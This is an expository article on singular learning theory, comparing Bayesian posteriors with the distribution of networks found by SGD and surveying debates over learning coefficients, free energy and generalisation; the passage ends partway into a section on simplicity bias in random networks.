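# Singular learning theory and the relation between Bayesian inference and gradient descent training

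## The two distributions being compared

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, is the branch of mathematical statistics that studies Bayesian learning in models where many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are such models because swapping two internal units, together with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. The theorems concern an idealised learner that assigns a probability to every setting of the network's weights and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive. In practice, engineers instead start from random weights and run stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small random batches of data. It is a central open question whether results about the Bayesian learner also predict what SGD finds, according to *Math for AI Safety*, a survey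 for mathematicians (Levine, 2026).

Bayesian inference produces a probability distribution over networks, whereas a training run produces only one network. To compare the two, we consider the distribution of networks that would result from repeating the run many times, each time with new random initial weights and a new random ordering of the data.

### Loss and the SGD update

A neural network computes a function f(x, w) of an input x and its weights w, a long list of numbers. The training data D are n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of inputs and correct answers. The loss measures how badly the network does on these pairs, and the common losses can all be interpreted in terms of probability. If the network's output fixes a probability p(y | x, w) for each possible answer y, the loss on one example is −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w), which is small when the correct answer had a high probability. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles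 via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) explains this for the two standard tasks, regression and classification. In regression, the answer follows a Gaussian centred on the network's output, with noise variance σ², and the loss is the squared error (y − f(x, w))²/(2σ²) plus a constant. In classification, the network gives each class a probability, and the loss is minus the log of the correct class's probability.

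Probabilities of independent examples multiply, so their losses add. If Lₙ(w) is the average loss over the n examples, then nLₙ(w) is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole data set under the weights w.

SGD lowers this quantity step by step. At step t it takes a random batch of examples, computes the average loss L_B on that batch, and moves the weights a little way against its gradient:

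wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L_B(wₜ)

The number η is the learning rate. The batch gradient equals the gradient over all the data plus a random error that averages to zero, called minibatch noise. If every batch contains the whole data set, this noise is zero and the procedure is plain gradient descent.

The initial weights are drawn at random, typically from independent Gaussians, and their distribution is the initialisation distribution P₀. Two runs with different starts, or with the same start and a different order of batches, will usually end at different weights. The endpoint distribution is the distribution of final weights over all such runs, and its definition does not involve Bayes' rule. It depends on the data and P₀, as well as the learning rate, the batch size and the stopping rule. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams take this view of training in *Early Stopping is Nonparametric Variational Inference*,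 where they treat gradient descent as a sampler whose paths leave random starting points and move towards modes, the peaks of the posterior density.

### Prior, posterior and temperature

A Bayesian starts from a prior φ(w), a probability density that expresses which weights are plausible before any data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product:

p(w | D) = φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)) / Z

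The result is the posterior, which is the prior reweighted by how well each parameter setting explains the data. The constant Z makes the total probability equal to one. It is called the evidence or marginal likelihood, and it is the probability of the data averaged over the prior.

A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power β, the inverse temperature, so its density is proportional to φ(w) exp(−βnLₙ(w)). It equals the prior at β = 0 and the ordinary posterior at β = 1, and it concentrates on the best-fitting weights as β grows without limit. Setting β = 2 has the same effect as counting every example twice. Some authors also apply the temperature to the prior, which gives a different distribution unless the prior is flat, so "tempered posterior" may refer to different distributions in different papers.

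A Gaussian prior can enter training through the initialisation or through the loss, and the two are often confused. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) puts the prior in the loss. Its negative logarithm is λw²/2 for each weight, up to a constant, which is the L2 penalty (or weight decay) that engineers add to discourage large weights. A training run may have both Gaussians, with unrelated variances, in which case one has to decide which to treat as the prior.

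### The proposal

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, a post that reports simulations on very small models, describes the proposed correspondence by treating the random initialisation as the prior and the loss over the batches as the negative log-likelihood. It then compares the distribution of SGD's weights after t updates with the posterior after the same t batches. In the notation above, φ = P₀, and the claim is that the endpoint distribution is close to P₀(w) times the exponential of minus the summed losses on the batches, suitably rescaled.

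This substitutes one set of terms for another, and nothing guarantees that it works. Bayes' rule evaluates every example at every possible setting of the weights, whereas an SGD run evaluates each batch only at the weights it has reached, and uses only the gradient there. The proposal therefore needs either a proof for particular models or a measurement, and the measurement can be made at three levels.

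The strictest test compares distributions over weights. A mismatch may be harmless, because swapping a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its outputs. Two distributions can therefore assign different probabilities to equivalent sets of weights and still assign the same probability to every function the network can compute.

A test over functions ignores such differences. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) run one in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, using tasks with two classes. They identify a function f with the string of labels that a network gives to a fixed set of examples. The prior P(f) is the probability that random weights produce f. The likelihood is 1 if f labels every training example correctly and 0 otherwise, so a function that fits the training set S has posterior probability P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that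 fit S. They compare this posterior with the probability that an optimiser, started from random weights, ends at f. To estimate the optimiser's probability, they train between ten thousand and a million networks and count how often each function appears. They stop each run after the first epoch (one full pass through the data) in which the network gets every training label right, except in some experiments that deliberately continue for longer, and they discard runs that never get that far. Networks that have only just fitted their data provide evidence about where training arrives, but much less about where it would settle after a very long run.

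The loosest test is whether the posterior and the training run pass through similar solutions in the same order, even if no probabilities match. As data accumulate, the posterior can shift most of its probability from one region of weight space to another. Training can also go in stages. Levine describes a solvable case, the deep linear network (a product of several weight matrices with nothing nonlinear between them), whose training error can fall in sudden drops separated by long plateaus.

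### Conditioning and equilibrium

People who say that SGD is roughly Bayesian may have either of two mechanisms in mind. On the conditioning account, training moves each random initialisation to a nearby solution, so the distribution of trained weights resembles the initialisation distribution conditioned on the data. On the equilibrium account, the noise in training perturbs the weights until their distribution stops changing and no longer depends on their initial values.

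*How To Think About Overparameterized Models*, a post, argues that training approximately conditions the initial distribution over weights on fitting the data. When a network has far more weights than data points, the weight settings that fit the data perfectly form a surface. The weights of large networks tend to move only a little during training, and near the surface the gradient points straight at it, so gradient descent should carry each starting point to roughly the closest point on the surface. The probability of ending at a given solution is then the total initial probability of the starting points that are closer to it than to any other solution. To get Bayes' rule from this, the post makes two further approximations, which it calls hand-wavy. It assumes that the surface curves about equally everywhere, and that the average initial density over the starting points that lead to a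 solution is proportional to the density at the solution itself.

A commenter objected that gradient descent is a local procedure that keeps no record of its starting point, so there is no reason to expect it to end at the solution nearest that point. The objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on how far the starting point is from the solutions. For example, if two weights must have a product of 1 and training starts from (2, 0), the nearest solution is about (2.11, 0.47), while gradient descent with very small steps ends at about (2.06, 0.49). The difference is small because the starting point is close to the curve of solutions, and the post's argument depends heavily on this being typical.

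The equilibrium account has a clean mathematical model in Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. In continuous time the weights follow

dw = −∇U(w) dt + √2 dB, with U(w) = βnLₙ(w) − log φ(w)

where dB is the random increment of Brownian motion. As Levine notes, this process has a stationary distribution, one that further running leaves unchanged, and its density is proportional to exp(−U), which is exactly the tempered posterior. Here the prior sits inside U as a penalty, and the initialisation plays no part in the final answer. SGD's own noise is a different matter, since it is not equal in all directions. Smith and Le acknowledge this and still propose that minibatch noise drives the weights towards minima with large evidence. Hennick and De Baerdemacker, in *Almost Bayesian*, make a more recent and more guarded claim,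 that the local steady state of SGD, if there is one, is in effect a tempered posterior that also accounts for which regions training can reach.

The two Bayesian accounts of SGD imply different results in simple experiments. Suppose someone doubles the variance of the starting weights without changing the loss or its penalty. The endpoints would change accordingly if the conditioning account is right, but not if the weights have reached equilibrium. Longer training also separates the accounts, because only equilibrium requires it. Evidence that final networks depend on their starting weights therefore supports the conditioning account and counts against the equilibrium account.

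### A model with two weights

The proposal holds exactly in a small linear model that outputs w₁ + w₂ and has a single noiseless data point requiring this sum to be 2. The loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², and its slope in each weight is w₁ + w₂ − 2, so every step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. The sum approaches 2 while the difference w₁ − w₂ stays constant. For example, a start at (3, 1) ends at (2, 0). Gradient descent therefore projects each starting point at a right angle onto the line w₁ + w₂ = 2.

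If the starting weights are drawn from N(0, I), they are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and their difference has distribution N(0, 2). Training doesn't change the difference, so the endpoints lie on the line and their difference is still N(0, 2). The noiseless posterior is N(0, I) conditioned on the sum being 2. The covariance between the sum and the difference is Var(w₁) − Var(w₂) = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. Conditioning on the sum therefore leaves the difference distributed as N(0, 2), so the posterior and the distribution of endpoints are the same.

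The general result comes from a paper by Alexander Matthews, Jiri Hron, Richard Turner and Zoubin Ghahramani on "sample-then-optimize" posterior sampling for Bayesian linear models, which appeared at the NIPS workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017). As Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020) restate it in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, the setting is linear regression with more weights than data points and no observation noise. Gradient descent that starts from weights drawn from the prior and runs to convergence then produces a sample from the posterior. The thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) adds that the samples are exact only in an idealised run with decreasing steps, and that finite steps give approximate samples.

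The procedure has to change when the data are noisy. For linear models, *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds fresh random noise to each target, draws a set of weights from the prior, and fits the perturbed targets with a penalty for moving away from that draw. *How To Think About Overparameterized Models* gets a similar effect by treating the noise as part of the model. Its example fits a line to 100 points with a true slope of 1, and gives each point its own noise term, which gradient descent adjusts along with the slope. Training ends with a perfect fit and a slope of 1.046, which the post interprets as approximately one draw from the posterior, not as a best estimate. Another commenter pointed out a drawback, which is that the fitted model has memorised the noise at each training input and would repeat it if the same input came up again.

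The agreement also depends on the shape of the initialisation. If the model and data point stay the same but the starting weights have variances 1 and 4, gradient descent still preserves the difference between the weights, which now has mean 0 and variance 1 + 4 = 5. Under the prior, the difference and the sum have covariance 1 − 4 = −3, and the sum has variance 5. Conditioning on a sum of 2 therefore gives the difference a posterior mean of (−3/5) × 2 = −1.2 and a variance of 5 − 9/5 = 3.2. Both distributions lie on the same line and fit the data perfectly, but their average weights differ. The posterior means are 0.4 and 1.6, because conditioning assigns more of the total to the weight with the larger prior variance. Gradient descent splits the correction evenly, so its endpoints average 1 and 1.

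A formula for posterior samples shows where the discrepancy comes from. The thesis *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) sets out the "pathwise" method, which draws w₀ from a Gaussian prior and then corrects it to agree with the data. Without observation noise the corrected draw is

w = w₀ + ΣΦᵀ(ΦΣΦᵀ)⁻¹(y − Φw₀)

where Σ is the prior covariance, Φ the matrix of inputs and y the vector of targets. In the example Φ is the row (1, 1), and the correction runs in the direction ΣΦᵀ, which is (1, 4). Gradient descent can only move along Φᵀ, which is (1, 1). The directions agree when Σ is a multiple of the identity. One could also restore agreement by writing w₂ as 2v and training v, whose starting variance is 1. That changes neither the functions that the model can express nor the prior over them, so the example exposes a general difference: a posterior over functions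 is the same in any coordinates, while the path of gradient descent depends on how the engineer has written the model down. He and colleagues report a condition of the same kind for infinitely wide networks, where the posterior reading of ordinary training fails because the starting functions vary in a different pattern from the one in which training changes them.

The two-weight model also shows how far conditioning is from equilibrium. Suppose there are many noisy observations of w₁ + w₂, so that batches differ. Minibatch noise changes the sum but never the difference, w₁ − w₂, so the endpoints still depend on the start however long the run. Langevin noise does change the difference. With the penalty that corresponds to an N(0, I) prior, the distribution of the difference converges to N(0, 2) from any start, but without a penalty its variance grows without limit.

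### Data and steps

Learning more also means something different in Bayesian inference and in training. A posterior changes only when new data arrive, so it is indexed by the number of examples n. Training is indexed by the number of steps t, which can grow while the data stay fixed.

Lyle and colleagues define training speed by the number of data points a model needs before it predicts the rest well. The log evidence for a data set is the sum of each example's log-probability given all the earlier ones, so a model that learns quickly in this sense has high evidence. For linear models, they can compute a lower bound on the evidence by gradient descent, but only by training to convergence on the first example, then on the first two, and so on, which ordinary SGD does not do. They conjecture that a similar mechanism operates in SGD, because a low sum of training losses means that updates from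 one batch also helped on other batches. In their experiments, an analogous sum for deep networks predicted final test accuracy.

When training passes through the data only once, the natural conversion is n = tB, where B is the batch size, and *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* uses it. This conversion is wrong for repeated passes. After ten epochs, a posterior updated on every batch would have counted each example ten times, so it would be a tempered posterior with β = 10 rather than the posterior for the dataset.

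One also cannot generally treat an unfinished run as a posterior at some intermediate temperature. In the two-weight model with starts from N(0, I), if gradient descent stops when the gap between the sum and its target has halved, the sum has mean 1 and variance 0.5 over many runs. The tempered posterior with the same mean has variance 1 (with unit observation noise, it occurs at β = ½). The recipe in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* supplies exactly the missing variance by perturbing the targets. A theorem about how the posterior moves as n grows can therefore be used to predict training only with an extra assumption that connects n to t, and the evidence for that assumption has to come from training runs.

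Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, are interested in this comparison because several internal mechanisms can fit the same training data yet behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Levine points out that a held-out test from the training distribution cannot distinguish such mechanisms. If the posterior described training well, its geometry would give researchers some way to estimate which mechanism a network has probably learned before it is used.

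## How the posterior behaves in a singular model

In the standard result taught in introductory statistics, the posterior narrows around a single best setting of the weights as data accumulate. Its shape approaches a Gaussian, and its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of data points. Neural networks do not meet the conditions for this result. Watanabe's theory gives a more general result, in which the posterior can put nearly all its probability on one kind of solution and then, after more data, move to a different kind.

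### Regular and singular models

The conditions concern the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's predictions change when the weights change slightly. Its entry for weights i and j is

I(w)ᵢⱼ = E[∂ᵢ log p(y | x, w) · ∂ⱼ log p(y | x, w)]

where ∂ᵢ is the slope with respect to weight i, and the average runs over inputs and over answers drawn from the model's own predictions. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That’s Good*, follow Watanabe's convention. A model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and this matrix is positive definite, which makes it invertible. Any other model is strictly singular.

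A simple singular model has two weights and outputs w₁w₂x. If the noise has variance 1 and the inputs have an average square of 1, the Fisher information matrix has w₂² and w₁² on its diagonal and w₁w₂ in the other two places. Its determinant is w₁²w₂² − (w₁w₂)² = 0, so the matrix is never invertible. This is because doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the output unchanged. At the origin all four entries are zero, so no small change in the weights affects the predictions to first order.

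The model w₁ + w₂ from the previous section is also singular, but its redundant direction is the same everywhere, so replacing the two weights with their sum gives a regular model. This fix does not work for the product. When the correct product is 0, the solutions are the two axes, which cross at the origin. At the origin, changing either weight alone leaves the output unchanged, but changing both does not. At any other point on the axes, only one of the weights can change without affecting the output.

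Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Scaling up such a unit's incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged. This symmetry is enough to make the network singular, but Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, called it boring in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024) because it is present at every setting of the weights. The theory is useful because different solutions have different amounts of degeneracy, and these differences affect the posterior.

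### Volume and the learning coefficient

The amount of degeneracy can be measured by volume. Let K(w) be the excess loss at w, which is how much worse the weights predict than the true distribution does, on average over unlimited data. (This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model.) Let V(ε) be the prior probability of all weights with excess loss below ε. Watanabe proved that, as ε goes to 0,

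V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers know as the real log canonical threshold or RLCT. The whole number m is the multiplicity, and it is 1 when there is no logarithm.

For a single weight w with a flat prior between −1 and 1, if K(w) = w², the excess loss is below ε when |w| < √ε. This has prior probability ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If K(w) = w⁴, the condition is |w| < ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. When ε = 0.0001, the nearly correct weights make up 1% of the prior in the first case and 10% in the second. A smaller λ means that the volume of nearly correct weights shrinks more slowly as ε decreases.

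Applying the same law to a small ball around one point gives the local learning coefficient (LLC) of that point. Where the excess loss looks like a sum of squares, the LLC is half the number of squares. In Murfet's example with ten weights, the LLC is 5 if the loss rises along all ten directions and 4 if two directions are free. If K(w) = c₁w₁² + … + c_k w_k², the volume is proportional to ε^(k/2)/√(c₁⋯c_k), so the curvatures change only the constant factor, not the LLC. Murfet and colleagues use this to criticise the large literature on "flat minima", much of which measures flatness by the sizes of the curvatures. In a singular model, the number of curved directions affects the volume more than their curvatures do once ε is small.

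The two-weight product shows where the multiplicity comes from. If the correct product is 1, the solutions form a smooth curve, the loss rises only at right angles to it, and λ = 1/2 with m = 1. If the correct product is 0, then K(w) = ½w₁²w₂², and K(w) < ε means |w₁w₂| < δ with δ = √(2ε). Under a flat prior on the square from −1 to 1, the weights that satisfy this condition have probability δ(1 − log δ). The exponent of ε is still 1/2, but the logarithm makes m = 2. The logarithm comes from the additional volume near the origin, where the two axes of solutions cross.

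Most singularities are too complicated for calculating volumes directly, so the formal definition of λ and m uses the zeta function ζ(z) = ∫K(w)^z φ(w) dw. Its largest pole is at z = −λ, and m is the order of that pole. The examples above give 1/(2z + 1) for w², 1/(4z + 1) for w⁴ and, ignoring the factor ½, 1/(2z + 1)² for the crossing, which agree with the volumes. In a regular model with d weights, λ is d/2. In a singular model, λ is at most d/2 if some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, and for networks it may be much smaller. λ also need not be a multiple of ½, so it only loosely counts parameters.

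### The free energy formula

The volume law determines how much total weight the posterior gives to a model or a region. The free energy Fₙ is minus the logarithm of the evidence Z, so a low free energy means a large share of the posterior. Suppose for the moment that the data are perfectly representative, so that each example adds exactly K(w) to the loss. Then Z is the prior average of exp(−nK(w)). Weights with excess loss far below 1/n count almost fully and those far above 1/n hardly count, which suggests that Z is roughly V(1/n). The exact statement is

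Z = ∫₀^∞ e^(−s) V(s/n) ds

and inserting the volume law gives a constant times n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm and adding the loss of the best weights w₀ gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1)

The last term is a random remainder that stays bounded as n grows. The difficult part of Watanabe's proof is showing that the result holds despite sampling noise, which arises because real data are not perfectly representative.

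The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the prior is positive near the best weights, and that the log-likelihood is analytic in the weights, meaning that near each point a power series reproduces it. The original version also required some setting of the weights to reproduce the true distribution exactly. The later version requires only "relatively finite variance", which means, roughly, that as the weights approach the optimum, the random part of the log-likelihood ratio shrinks in step with its average. ReLU networks fit the analyticity assumption poorly, because a ReLU has a corner at zero. The formula describes a fixed model as n goes to infinity, with no guarantee about how large n has to be.

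A more familiar formula has d/2 in place of λ. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) scores a model by nLₙ + (d/2) log n, where Lₙ is the loss of its best-fitting weights and lower is better. It comes from the Laplace approximation, which treats the posterior as a Gaussian around its peak. A Gaussian has a width of about 1/√n in each of the d directions, so its volume is about n^(−d/2). Murfet and colleagues call the use of this formula for neural networks a serious mathematical error, since a network's posterior does not narrow in every direction. (Smith and Le relied on the same approximation in their account of SGD and acknowledged that it does not strictly apply.)

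The difference between the two formulas is large. Take a network with 500,000 weights, trained to sort 50,000 images into ten classes. The BIC penalty is 250,000 × log 50,000, or about 2.7 million. Random guessing has a loss of log 10 per image, or about 115,000 in total, so even a network that predicted every label perfectly would score far worse than random guessing. With λ in place of d/2, the perfect network scores better than random guessing if λ is below about 10,600. The formula with λ therefore removes one classical reason for expecting large networks to fail, although it does not show that λ is that small for any particular network.

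A Bayesian predicts by averaging the predictions of all weights under the posterior, and λ also determines the expected excess loss of this average on a new example, which is λ/n plus terms that shrink faster. This is because the free energy, like the log evidence, adds up over successive examples. Its expected excess part grows like λ log n, so the next example adds λ log(n+1) − λ log n, which is about λ/n. With λ = 5 and 1,000 examples, the excess loss is about 0.005.

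This result does not apply to a trained network, even if SGD samples from the posterior perfectly, because a single run does not average over the posterior. The expected excess loss for a single draw also includes a second quantity, the singular fluctuation. In a regular model, this excess loss is d/n, twice that of the posterior average. Murfet and colleagues give an excess loss of C/n for the best-fitting weights, where C equals d/2 in a regular model and is generally larger than λ in a singular one.

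### A transition between two regions

The free energy formula also applies to individual regions of weight space, as long as each region has its own best point in its interior. A region's posterior probability is proportional to exp(−F), where F is the free energy calculated from that region's loss and λ. A region with a somewhat higher loss but a lower λ can therefore have nearly all the probability until the sample size becomes large enough for the difference in loss to outweigh the difference in λ.

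Suppose region A has an excess loss of 0.01 per example and λ = 1, while region B has no excess loss and λ = 5. If both have m = 1 and the same constant term, the difference is

F_B − F_A = 4 log n − 0.01n

At n = 1,000 this is about 17.6, so A is more probable than B by a factor of about 40 million. The two are equally probable when 0.01n = 4 log n, at about n = 3,200. At n = 5,000 the difference is about −16, and B is more probable by a factor of several million. The change is fairly abrupt, with A's share falling on average from 90% to 10% over about 500 examples. In a regular model with a single best point, no such change can happen at large n, because the posterior has already concentrated around that point.

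The crossover at about 3,200 examples is only an estimate. If region B's prior probability is lower by a factor of e⁵, or about 150, the crossover moves to about 3,800. Sampling noise can have a larger effect. If the model is a regression with unit noise, the difference between the two regions' total losses after 3,200 examples has a standard deviation of about 8, which can move the crossover by some 900 examples in either direction. The formula predicts that the posterior will eventually favor B, and roughly when, but the transition may occur at quite different sample sizes in two data sets from the same source.

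Murfet acknowledged to Filan that the theory alone could not guarantee such transitions in practice, since nobody knows the lower-order terms in the formula. One has to look at actual posteriors. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) does so for a network small enough to analyse almost completely. The network's task is to compress six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two hidden dimensions and then reconstruct them. Its 18 parameters are the coordinates of six points in the plane, one for each input, and six biases.

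Some of the solutions are regular polygons. In one, the six points form a hexagon. In another, five form a pentagon and the sixth is at zero, so the network ignores that input. For each solution, λ is half the number of parameter directions that change the output. Rotating the whole figure never changes the output, which leaves 17 directions for the hexagon and λ = 8.5. At the pentagon, moving the sixth point slightly in the plane or changing its bias also has no effect, which leaves 14 directions and λ = 7.

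| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon with a positive sixth bias | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The pentagon should therefore have more of the posterior at small n and the hexagon at large n. The variant in the middle row has the same λ as the hexagon and a higher loss, so based on the leading terms it never has more of the posterior than the hexagon. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior at different data sizes and found the main transition the formula predicts. As a separate question, they also looked for similar changes during SGD training.

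This is good evidence that the asymptotic formula can work at modest n, but the case is favourable because λ can be derived by hand and there are only 18 parameters. Even here the assumptions fail in places, since the network uses ReLUs and its loss is not analytic at the solutions where four of the points form a square.

### Finite data and inexact singularities

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob doubts that the formula describes large networks, even when they learn in a fully Bayesian way. He accepts the theorem and agrees that its prediction is always accurate beyond some n, but he objects that this n may be far larger than any real data set. The theory holds the number of weights fixed while n grows, whereas real networks have an enormous number of weights. In the worst case, he argues, the n required to guarantee the prediction grows exponentially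 with some power of the number of weights.

He also argues that the singularities in real networks are only approximate. A network that adds numbers on a circle, for example, may use smooth functions that approximate the addition, and the remaining error doesn't vanish with more data. Exact singularities are rare among possible loss functions, and almost any small change to the loss removes them. Apart from the effects of exact symmetries of the architecture, the posterior would then usually behave like that of a regular model as n goes to infinity.

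For example, suppose a model has one weight and K(w) = w⁴ + 0.001w². Near zero the square term dominates, so the learning coefficient λ is exactly 1/2. But the posterior only becomes narrow enough for the square term to matter at around n = 1,000,000. With much less data than that, the free energy grows as if λ were 1/4, the coefficient of the idealised loss w⁴. For any realistic data set, 1/4 is therefore the right value to use. The approximation is harmless here because a wide range of n separates the two behaviours.

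Vaintrob claims that large networks often have no such separation. He considers a model that has to factor a matrix into two smaller ones. This is a simplified version of LoRA, a method that represents a weight matrix, or a change to one, as a product of thinner matrices. The singular learning prediction holds only if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are exactly zero and n is much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest nonzero singular value. In trained networks, most singular values instead follow a smooth power law, with the i-th one close to i^(−α) for an α of around 0.3 to 0.5, so no cutoff separates large values from negligible ones. If α is 0.5, then 1/s² for the i-th direction is i, and new directions continually become relevant as data accumulate. Vaintrob reports that the singular prediction does not match even the growth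 rate of the true free energy.

His other example is a network that learns modular addition. Physicists have analysed its posterior with mean-field theory, which treats each neuron as an independent draw from a common distribution. To first order, the free energy depends on that distribution and not on any region around a singular point. Watanabe's λ is always a rational number, but the quantity that replaces it here is not.

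The dispute is partly about what measurements of λ mean. If the likelihood is tempered with temperature T = 1/β, the average total loss rises by about λ for every unit of T. For K(w) = w² the average of nK is T/2, and for w⁴ it is T/4, so λ is again 1/2 and 1/4. Physicists call such a rate a heat capacity, and it exists whether or not a singularity determines its value. Vaintrob considers much of the experimental work on singular learning theory very good. He thinks these experiments have measured real thermodynamic properties of networks, and that the results would hold even if the theory of singularities turned out not to apply.

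Vaintrob acknowledges that worst-case estimates are often far too pessimistic, calls his step from matrix factorisation to real networks sketchy, and leaves out much of the mathematics. Murfet generally holds that experiments have to decide whether the asymptotic formula is valid, and says the results in small models have been better than he expected. He also told Filan that it remains unclear how relevant these transitions are to very large models. The polygon experiment doesn't answer Vaintrob's objection, which is about high dimension, but it does place the burden on him to show that the failures he describes are typical of the networks people train.

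Skalse (2023) raises a related doubt in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* about whether the most singular points ever dominate the posterior. His example is the loss min(|x|, |y|), whose minima are the two axes. This loss is not analytic, and the posterior spreads evenly along the axes instead of gathering where they cross. With a flat prior on the square from −1 to 1, the smaller square from −0.1 to 0.1 holds about 10% of the probability however large n is.

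The analytic counterpart is the two-weight product with loss ½w₁²w₂². Its posterior eventually concentrates on the crossing, but very slowly, because the crossing differs from the rest of the axes only in its multiplicity. With a million examples, the smaller square holds about 39% of the probability, and reaching 90% would take roughly 10³⁹ examples. Skalse is therefore right about such crossings for practical purposes, even when all the assumptions hold. The effect is much stronger when two regions differ in λ. If their losses are equal, a difference of 1/2 favors the region with the smaller λ by a factor of about 1,000 at a million examples.

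### Whether λ explains generalisation

Skalse's main objection, which would stand even if the formula were accurate at every n, is that low λ has no necessary connection with simplicity. A large network can represent many functions that fit its training data, most of which would do badly on new inputs, but training usually finds one that does well. Some popular accounts had suggested that singular learning theory explains this, on the grounds that the posterior concentrates on solutions with low λ and that such solutions are simple.

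*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* supports this with a model that fits polynomials of degree four using 15 weights:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The only data point is (1, 1), which both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lower λ. The constant term is the product of five weights, and there are more ways to change those weights while keeping the product at 0 than while keeping it at 1. The model should therefore learn x⁴, even though most people would call the constant function simpler.

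The example needs a correction. With a single data point, changing θ₁ always changes the prediction, so the loss has exactly one curved direction at every solution, and λ = 1/2 for all of them. With enough data to determine all five coefficients, λ is 5/2 whether the true function is 1 or x⁴, but the multiplicity is 7 for the constant and 11 for x⁴. As Skalse says, there is therefore more prior volume close to x⁴ than close to the constant, but only by a factor that is a power of a logarithm. His general point doesn't depend on this, because parameterizing the same set of functions differently can make almost any of them the more degenerate one.

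Murfet accepted that such models exist and replied that λ was never meant to measure simplicity in the abstract. The usual abstract measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a function, which does not depend on any particular network. The learning coefficient λ measures how much more information is needed to improve an approximate solution within a given model. When m = 1, halving the tolerance ε multiplies the volume of acceptable weights by 2^(−λ), so each halving requires λ more bits. In some models, refining a constant function could easily require more information than refining a complicated one. Murfet thinks the two measures are related, but they are not the same.

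*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* argues more broadly that a learner's generalisation depends on its prior and on its parameter–function map, which assigns a function to each setting of the weights. Skalse says that the theory abstracts away from both and so cannot explain generalisation. Patrick Foré, of the University of Amsterdam, replied that this cannot be right as stated, because λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map, and the Bayesian error λ/n is a statement about generalisation. Foré is correct about the definitions, but the theorem holds for every analytic map, including ones that generalise badly from small samples, so it cannot by itself explain what is special about neural networks. To explain that, one would have to show that λ is small for the kinds of functions that occur in practice.

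There is some evidence that λ is lower when the true distribution is simpler. Suppose a network with three hidden units generates the data and the model has four. The spare unit can be inactive in several ways, or can take over part of another unit's contribution to the output, and each possibility adds degeneracy. A commenter on the post used this argument to suggest that data from smaller networks give a lower λ. Murfet and colleagues report experiments in small ReLU and SiLU networks (SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU) in which λ rose with the complexity of the true distribution. Skalse thinks low λ probably goes with simplicity in neural networks, but he objects that this is an additional assumption, and that with it one could explain generalisation without singular learning theory.

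Murfet then distinguished two questions that are both called the generalisation puzzle. The first is how a model with far more weights than data points can generalise at all, given that the BIC seems to rule it out. He thinks the theory nearly answers this, subject to doubts about whether the infinite-data limit is the right one and whether the theory's technical conditions hold. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people care about. He agreed that the theory has no deep answer to this yet, and that some introductions to it had given readers the wrong impression. Skalse said this was exactly his criticism, and later added a note to his post recommending Murfet's comment. Both expect the theory to be more useful for understanding abrupt changes in what a model has learned.

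Skalse and Murfet differ more about SGD. Skalse, the critic of the theory, does not consider its Bayesian assumption a serious problem, because he thinks experiments have shown that gradient descent is quite similar to sampling from a posterior. Murfet told Skalse that he probably sees a larger gap between the two than Skalse does. In the interview with Filan, Murfet said that expecting SGD to go through the same transitions as the posterior is "not a theoretically justified step" in any rigorous sense.

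## The view that trained networks are close to posterior samples

Skalse's confidence in the Bayesian picture rests partly on experiments he ran at Oxford with Chris Mingard, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Ard Louis. The group holds that SGD finds functions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability, and that random networks strongly favour simple functions. They conclude that this preference, which exists before training, is the main reason neural networks generalise.

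### Which functions random weights produce

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured the preference in a network small enough that they could count how often each function appeared. The network has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one binary output. The inputs can take 128 combinations of values, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, and the network can express nearly all of them. If random weights produced them all equally often, no function would realistically appear twice in a sample.

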